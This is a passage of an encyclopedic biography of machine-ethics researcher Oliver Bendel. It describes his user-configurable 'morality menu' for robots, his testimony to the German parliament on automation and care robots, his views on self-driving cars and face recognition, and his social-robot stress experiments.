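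This is closer to manners than morality, but other switches control whether MOBO pays compliments, answers with prejudice or threatens the user. A user can thus choose a chatbot that behaves badly, but if nobody else uses it, it threatens only her. An assistant that makes phone calls is different because the restaurant employee who answers can't change its settings.

In 2022 Bendel and Marc Heimann adapted the menu for Lio, a care robot made by the Swiss company F&P Robotics. Lio could already move, sense its surroundings and talk, but the people it cared for could not adjust its moral and social behaviour. The new module, CARE-MOMO, lets these people use sliders on a display to switch functions on or off in three categories. Bendel and Heimann's *The CARE-MOMO Project* describes a prototype meant to help F&P Robotics decide what to include in the product. The company could adopt all or part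 of it and improve it after testing in care facilities. Until such tests take place, it is unclear whether frail or confused residents can use the sliders or want to.

Another student, Simon Giller, tried to make menu settings portable. His 2020 bachelor's thesis proposed a morality markup language, a standard text format in which people could record their moral rules for different machines to read. He tested the format in one scenario and left a shared vocabulary for moral terms to later work.

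In the summer of 2026, Apple gave Siri sliders that control how fast and how expressively it speaks. *The Morality Menu as a Model for Siri?*, a post on the website about Bendel's work, compares them with his 2018 design for voice assistants. The post offers no evidence that Apple knew of the design. Siri's sliders are a matter of taste, while Bendel's slider had a moral purpose, because a mechanical voice reminds listeners that they are talking to a machine.

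### Whose values?

Critics often told Bendel that moral machines must fail because there is no single ethics to program into them. The menu is part of his reply. He argues that in a household only the morality of the residents and owners counts, and that the robot does what its owner would do. Customers can choose an animal-friendly vacuum cleaner just as they choose fair trade or organic products.

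Letting users set the rules works best when the choice affects only the person who makes it. A spider is affected by the settings but doesn't choose them, and two people who share a flat may want opposite settings. In care, the conflict may be with the institution. When Bendel drafted a patient declaration in 2018 in which people state whether and how a robot may treat them, he noted that their instructions might go against the business interests of the hospital or nursing home, or against personal interests.

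At a workshop, someone asked whether the menu should also let owners use the vacuum cleaner to torment cats. In *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* (2019), Bendel answers that the law prohibits this and that any menu must comply with the law. Others at the workshop objected that people agree on many moral questions. Bendel grants that they may, and points out that LADYBIRD's protection of ladybirds is hard-wired. The robot is a hybrid, with one rule set by its makers and others that the owner can change.

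Bendel concedes that letting the owner kill spiders but not ladybirds is open to dispute. He suggests that the robot could require the owner to justify the setting before accepting it, or provide information that might change the owner's mind. He expects commercial moral machines to be full of prejudices, because manufacturers want to satisfy their customers.

His appeal to the law settles the case of cats but not spiders, since the menu would still offer a setting he considers immoral. Asking the user for a justification is more promising. But if the robot accepts any answer, the question only adds a delay. If it rejects bad answers, it needs its own moral standard, and the designer has to make the decision that the menu was supposed to leave to the user.

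### Bendel's approach among others

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers that describe 48 machines. It builds on an older distinction between top-down systems, whose designers start from a moral theory or rules, and bottom-up systems, which learn from data. Some systems combine the two. Bendel's decision trees are clearly top-down. HAPPY HEDGEHOG is also top-down, because it learned only to recognise hedgehogs, not that it should spare them. The menu is top-down too, although the user makes the final selection from rules the designers wrote. LIEBOT falls outside the survey, which excludes work that explores ethics through unethical behaviour and gives a lying program as its example.

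The survey classifies machines partly by the ethical theory behind them, such as consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. LADYBIRD is hard to classify in this way. Bendel anticipated the complaint that his decision trees neglect such theories and risk reflecting a layman's understanding of ethics. He replied that developers could explain the theory in a separate document, and that workable models make people less afraid of moral machines.

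Tolmeijer and colleagues also describe the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An aircraft's autopilot is an implicit agent, because its designers built it for safety but gave it no moral premises. An explicit agent has such premises in its programming or reasoning. LADYBIRD is between the two. Its code contains the rule to stop for ladybirds, but the reasons for the rule are in notes for the developers, and deleting those notes wouldn't change what the robot does. Bendel nevertheless thinks that writing these reasons down is, "in a certain sense", what produces the moral machine.

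## Books, policy advice, public views and current position

According to *Scientist*, Bendel has produced more than 600 publications since 1998, about 250 of them encyclopedia articles. Most of his books are either collections of specialists' chapters that he edits or dictionaries of short entries.

### Books

| Book | Publisher and year | Bendel's role | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Die Moral in der Maschine* ("Morality in the Machine") | Heise Medien, 2016 | Author | His own articles on robot ethics and machine ethics |
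| *Pflegeroboter* ("Care Robots") | Springer Gabler, 2018 | Editor | Robots in nursing and care |
| *Handbuch Maschinenethik* ("Handbook of Machine Ethics") | Springer VS, 2019 | Editor | Machine ethics and neighbouring fields |
| *Maschinenliebe* ("Machine Love") | Springer Gabler, 2020 | Editor | Love dolls and sex robots |
| *Soziale Roboter* ("Social Robots") | Springer Gabler, 2021 | Editor | Robots made to deal with people and animals |

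*Die Moral in der Maschine* is a book for general readers. Its articles, from 2012 to 2016, first appeared in Swiss and German newspapers, magazines and websites, according to the FHNW blog post *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengrösse* (Straumann, 2016). *Pflegeroboter* (Bendel, 2018) has an open licence, so anyone can read it for free and reuse its chapters with credit.

Bendel's *Handbuch Maschinenethik* was published in mid-October 2019 after three years of preparation, according to *A Handbook on Machine Ethics*, a post on the website about his work. It covers machine ethics, robot ethics, the ethics and philosophy of technology, and robot law, with chapters in German and English. Bendel wanted a counterpart to the American research that dominates the field. Most contributors come from Europe and Asia, according to *About the "Handbuch Maschinenethik"*, including the philosophers Julian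 Nida-Rümelin and Catrin Misselhorn and the legal scholar Eric Hilgendorf.

*Learning How to Behave* describes a handbook chapter by two researchers at American universities, Bertram Malle of Brown and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts, on the moral competence a robot needs if people are to trust it. The handbook also contains Bendel's accounts of his prototypes. Both posts about the handbook describe it as "unique", but they come from the website about his own work and are closer to publicity than to a scholarly review.

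Bendel's dictionaries give students and practitioners short definitions. They include *400 Keywords Informationsethik* (2019), *300 Keywords Soziale Robotik* (2021), *450 Keywords Digitalisierung* (2022) and *110 Keywords Wirtschaftsethik*, on business ethics, all published by Springer Gabler. Another covers generative AI. Bendel also writes fiction and poetry, including haiku and novels for mobile phones.

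### Robots and work: the Bundestag in 2016

On 22 June 2016, the Digital Agenda committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, held a public discussion on how robotics affects work, business and society. The official agenda, *Auswirkungen der Robotik auf Arbeit, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2016), lists Bendel as one of five experts. Another was Raúl Rojas, who had denied that robots can lie.

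In *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch*, his written answers to the committee, Bendel (2016) expected automation to create jobs at first and remove them in the longer term, even in the robot industry. He recommended retraining for workers who wanted it and suggested a "robot quota", a limit on the share of robots in a company. He thought that if a company made its profits with many robots and few employees, society should receive a share, perhaps through an unconditional basic income. He also thought a robot tax could be as sensible as a quota.

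The quota is easier to imagine in a car factory than in an office, because a company can count its welding robots but it is unclear what would qualify as one software agent. Bendel pointed out that software agents cost little and that companies can copy them at will, which made heavy losses of office jobs plausible. He suggested a criterion that avoids counting, under which a tax or a quota could be justified as soon as a robot replaces an employee. This is harder to apply when a program takes over only part of several people's jobs.

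He was more definite about automated decisions, saying that a machine should analyse a case and explain its result, and a human should then decide. He had little objection to software that predicts where crimes will happen so that the police can prevent them, although he thought residents might become uneasy if more officers appeared without explanation. He objected more to software that singles out people who have done nothing wrong. He did not believe that anyone could make automated decisions in complex settings neutral enough to rule out discrimination. He thought publishing the source code might produce only sham transparency, because few people can read it.

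This two-stage procedure protects people only if the human has the time and confidence to overrule the machine. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may change very few of them, and Bendel does not address this problem in his answers.

Bendel supported an ethics commission for the information society, provided its members argued like scholars. He complained that existing commissions gave too much room to moral theology. He thought politicians and managers should bear more responsibility than programmers. He called the computing societies' codes of conduct a "toothless tiger" because membership is voluntary and expulsion is the worst penalty.

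Bendel has also reviewed proposals for German and Austrian ministries and served on the jury that selected the German Internet Institute, now the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. He is on the board of trustees of the Daimler and Benz Foundation. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) drew on his classification of police robots in a January paper on robotics in policing.

### Care robots: the Bundestag in 2019

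Bendel returned to the Bundestag on 20 February 2019 for a discussion of robots in care. *Robotics in the care sector* (2019), a page from the parliament's technology assessment office (TAB), lists three main topics: what robots can contribute to good care, how to design them, and what role automation should play. Graf, Hülsken-Giesler and colleagues (2019) summarise the experts' positions in *Robotik in der Pflege*.

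Bendel discussed three robots, Pepper, Robear and P-Care. He distinguished personal autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life, from informational autonomy, her control over data about herself. A well-designed robot tends to strengthen a patient's personal autonomy and weaken her informational autonomy. It also relieves nurses of strenuous and repetitive work, but they may lose variety and some of their freedom to set priorities, and the robot can monitor them too.

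He also listed moral questions that a designer of care robots would have to settle, such as what the robot should do if several people need it at once and how it should respond to a patient who asks it to injure or kill them.

As one safeguard, Bendel proposed the patient declaration he had drafted in 2018, which would cover surgical, therapy and care robots. He also wanted nursing homes to have well-founded, binding guidelines, but above all he wanted contracts and laws that strengthen the rights of the people affected. A hospital can withhold a robot operation from one patient, but a robot driving down a corridor films everyone there, including residents who have refused it. The declaration alone cannot protect those residents, so a rule for the whole building is needed.

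Peter Tackenberg, who spoke for the German nurses' association DBfK, wanted politicians to go further and impose a moratorium on robots in personal care services. He believed that machines will never match human judgement and empathy in a particular situation, and that politicians should first improve staffing, pay and working conditions. He argued that automation would only be an extra burden without a functioning care system.

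Bendel's alternative is a "tandem" of human and robot. In a 2016 magazine interview summarised by Straumann, he said that the carer supplies closeness and warmth and steps in when the robot makes a mistake, while the robot reduces the workload and the costs. This assumes that people can divide care into tasks for each partner. Manfred Hülsken-Giesler, a nursing scholar at the 2019 discussion, doubted that they can, because practical work and attention to a person's feelings are hardly separable in nursing. For example, a nurse who helps a patient eat also notices if the patient is unusually quiet.

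This objection is weaker when robots only fetch and carry. Alexander Huhn of the Catholic charity Caritas reported that about 15% of residential care posts in his Bavarian district were vacant. Caritas planned five years of trials with two robots from the German Aerospace Center, and Huhn thought robots could bring tablets and drinks. Tackenberg also accepted technology that supports nurses, and Bendel agreed that robots can imitate conversation or a hug but cannot replace either. Tackenberg and Bendel disagreed mainly about whether the use of robots should be delayed until politicians have improved conditions for nurses.

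### Robots that admit to being machines

Bendel spoke at the European Parliament in Brussels on 8 September 2016, at an event on the merging of humans and machines. According to *A Decade Before Article 50*, a 2026 post on the website about his work, he presented GOODBOT, which repeatedly told users it was only a machine. On 8 November 2017 he spoke online to the "Digital Europe" working group and asked whether a care robot should do the same.

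Bendel proposed applying Bertolt Brecht's *V-Effekt*, or alienation effect, to robots. Brecht's plays interrupt the story to remind the audience that it is watching a play. Robots would similarly pause occasionally to point out that they are machines. Bendel told the Bundestag committee that people would most readily accept robots that do not resemble humans too closely and are clearly subordinate.

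Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious. According to the post, these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, ten years after the Brussels talk. Bendel was therefore an early advocate of the idea, but nothing in the post shows that his talk influenced the law. His proposal also goes further than the Act's duty to inform, which a single notice at the start of a chat could satisfy without interrupting the illusion later.

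### Human lives in traffic

In his 2018 keynote, Bendel argued that people can judge the opportunities and risks of AI and robotics only for particular areas of use. He wants strict limits on their use in traffic.

In ti&m's *Digital ethics*, an interview with a Swiss IT company, Bendel recalls a formula from 2012 that a car could use to count and rank its possible victims. He advised against using it. He says the ethics commission that the German transport minister set up in 2016 reached the same conclusion.

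Bendel himself gave a good argument for letting the car decide. He told the newspaper *Der Sonntag* in March 2016 that a human driver in an accident may face no moral question, because everything happens too fast for anything but reflexes. A car can evaluate many observations in an instant and choose whether to brake, swerve or drive on, so it does face a moral question.

Bendel still opposed giving machines this choice. In his answers to the Bundestag, he wrote that saving the larger number is not always the best solution, and that the good of a group does not automatically justify sacrificing an individual. He also argued that people who leave moral decisions to machines may forget how to make them, and that if a machine's decision kills someone, the bereaved can hardly direct their anger or grief at the machine.

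Misselhorn takes the opposite approach in *Maschinenethik*. She expects machines to increasingly make moral decisions that affect people's lives, and concludes that researchers should develop an "artificial morality" for them. She leaves open whether machines can act morally and whether they should be allowed to, and discusses both questions with examples such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Her argument challenges Bendel's position, because a car without a moral rule can still hit someone. If it always brakes in a straight line, its designers have in effect decided that the person ahead bears the risk.

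Bendel wanted to keep autonomous cars out of such situations. In 2016 he favoured hybrid cars in which the driver can intervene, and he would have allowed autonomous driving on motorways but banned it in cities "at the moment" because cities were too complicated. This avoids many dilemmas without ranking anyone. But he did not consider in the interview that if autonomous cars crash less often than human drivers, keeping them out of cities means more people die.

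### How machine morality differs from human morality

Bendel regards machine morality as a simulation, because machines have no consciousness or free will. He told the Bundestag committee that human morality is, at best, a mixture of innate, trained and self-chosen elements. A machine can hardly acquire this mixture, so it can never weigh a situation as individually as a person can. In his view, most moral machines would remain "fundamentalists" that stick rigidly to rules. Machines that learn can be more flexible, but they may learn from bad influences and draw the wrong conclusions. Meta-rules could limit the damage.

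The comparison with fundamentalists fits GOODBOT and LADYBIRD better than Miss Tammy, which was not limited to cases listed in advance. Six years before ChatGPT, Bendel claimed that machines will never judge individual situations as well as people do. Unlike his claim that machines lack consciousness, this one depends on how flexible they are.

Bendel told ti&m that Susan Anderson and Ronald Arkin, two other machine ethics researchers, think machines should follow moral rules more reliably than humans and could even set an example for them. Arkin worked on an artificial conscience for combat robots, meant to reduce civilian harm. Bendel respects the approach but prefers to transfer an individual's own beliefs to a machine, for example with a morality menu. This also transfers the person's faults. Anderson and Arkin's approach requires someone to decide which morality is exemplary.

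His expectations of AI have risen over the years. In *Machine morality reflects certain aspects of human morality*, an interview from the coronavirus pandemic, he said a system that could solve every problem humans can was "light years away". In the later ti&m interview, he said AI surpasses particular aspects of human intelligence every day. According to *Abstracts*, a page of summaries of his papers, by 2025 he thought a universal robot for the mass market was likely in the foreseeable future, with language models helping it talk, perceive and move. He expected it to be one of the most powerful human tools and to cause individual, social and ecological problems.

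### Inferring character from faces

In a 2018 paper, *The Uncanny Return of Physiognomy*, Bendel argued that some developers of face recognition were reviving physiognomy, the old pseudoscience of reading a person's character from their looks. He argued that they did this, knowingly or not, when they tried to detect personality, political views or sexual orientation in photographs. Physiognomy reached what Bendel calls its "dubious climax" in the 18th century with the Swiss writer Johann Caspar Lavater.

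Lavater relied on intuition, whereas such software can be tested against data. A system that predicts a trait better than chance has found some pattern, but the pattern may lie in the hairstyle, the lighting or the choice of photograph rather than the face itself. Even an accurate system could expose something that a person has good reason to keep private. Bendel similarly doubts that software for selecting job applicants finds the best candidates, and he would object to machines making such judgements even if it did.

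Bendel wants to restrict the use of face recognition severely, but not to ban research on it. He warns about surveillance in public places and about systems trained mostly on white faces, which can bring Black people under suspicion. He sees legitimate uses in historical research and the study of emotions. In his own work, he drew the line at inferring character from faces, though BESTBOT did use them to estimate age and detect passing moods.

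Bendel is more relaxed about face recognition for animals. In a paper on brown bears in the Alps, he and Ali Yürekkirmaz proposed using it to protect bears and people. Fixed cameras would come first, followed by drones and ground robots. A control centre would assess the images and intervene if necessary.

### Social robots and the small-talk experiment

Much of Bendel's recent research concerns social robots. Since 2022 he has been an associated researcher with the Potsdam Embodied Cognition Group at the University of Potsdam, where he works with psychologists including Katharina Kühne and Martin Fischer. Through this collaboration, his work has come to include controlled experiments, which his student projects usually lacked.

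One online experiment tested the "uncanny valley", the hypothesis that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until a near-perfect likeness suddenly becomes eerie. Participants read a text about either robots as companions or a neutral topic, then rated pictures of robots. The more human a robot looked, the less they liked and trusted it and the creepier they found it. The decline was steady, without the initial rise the hypothesis predicts. The text about companions made people like and trust the robots more overall, but did not remove the effect of human-likeness. The result fits Bendel's earlier advice against making robots too similar to people.

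In a study published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference, Kühne, Klöffel, Bendel and Fischer tested whether small talk with a robot helps people recover from stress. According to *Abstracts*, 98 participants first did a Stroop task online. In the usual version of this task, people see the name of one colour printed in another, such as "red" in blue ink, and must name the ink. They then entered one of three conditions:

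- scripted small talk with a simulated NAO, a small humanoid robot;
- a neutral story told by the same simulated robot;
- no intervention.

Both the small talk and the story reduced stress. Small talk showed only a tendency to work better. It also helped people stay in a good mood and reduced negative feelings. People who were more stressed after the task benefited more, while those with chronic stress benefited less. A statistical analysis suggested that the robot reduced stress partly by changing people's positive feelings.

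The title *Small Talk with a Robot Reduces Stress and Improves Mood* is accurate but omits how well listening to the robot tell a story worked. Listening involves no conversation, so distraction or a friendly voice could explain much of the benefit. No participants chatted with a human or heard the story without a robot, so the experiment cannot show how much the robot itself contributed. With about 33 people per condition, if the groups were equal, a small difference between talking and listening would also be hard to detect. The robot was a scripted simulation on a screen, and the stress came from a short task. The experiment supports a brief calming effect in that setting but provides little evidence about living with a robot or about lasting stress.

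Bendel's other current subject is wearable social robots, which are small enough to carry around the neck, on clothes or in a bag. He sees them as extensions of a person's senses and means of expression. With Tamara Siegmann, he examined whether one model, AIBI, could accompany astronauts to Mars, where its low weight would be an advantage. They found it well suited in principle but wanted better interaction and communication first. In another paper, he argued that such robots could give disabled people care and information anywhere, but warned that a device worn all day threatens privacy and intimacy.

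He also works on AI for blind people. In 2025 he and Doris Jovic presented a prototype that connects public wildlife webcams to a language model, which describes the animals aloud. The descriptions are sometimes wrong. Bendel had earlier tested a similar app, Be My Eyes, and noticed the moral problem that blind users depend on the provider's values, because the provider can refuse to describe certain things.

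Jaudas's *Oliver Bendel* (2026), a press photograph for the Swiss newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger*, shows him behind Alpha Mini, a small robot he has used in a learning project for primary schools. The caption quotes the line "We are relieved that these machines still fall over."

### Teaching and the visiting post in Potsdam

Bendel remains a professor at the FHNW School of Business. *AI Ethics at the FHNW* describes his module on ethics and technology assessment in the new Business AI degree programme in Olten. Students learn to trace where data comes from and where it goes, discuss bias, and study annotated decision trees and moral prompt engineering. He also teaches ethics to students of business information systems, geomatics and data science, and offers electives on social robots.

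From 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2027 he is also a visiting scholar at the University of Potsdam. According to *Oliver Bendel Joins the University of Potsdam as Visiting Scholar*, he approaches information ethics and robot ethics by first establishing what a system does, which data it processes and what effects it has, and then asking whether its use is right. He keeps these findings separate from the moral premises because a description of a robot cannot by itself determine how people ought to use it.
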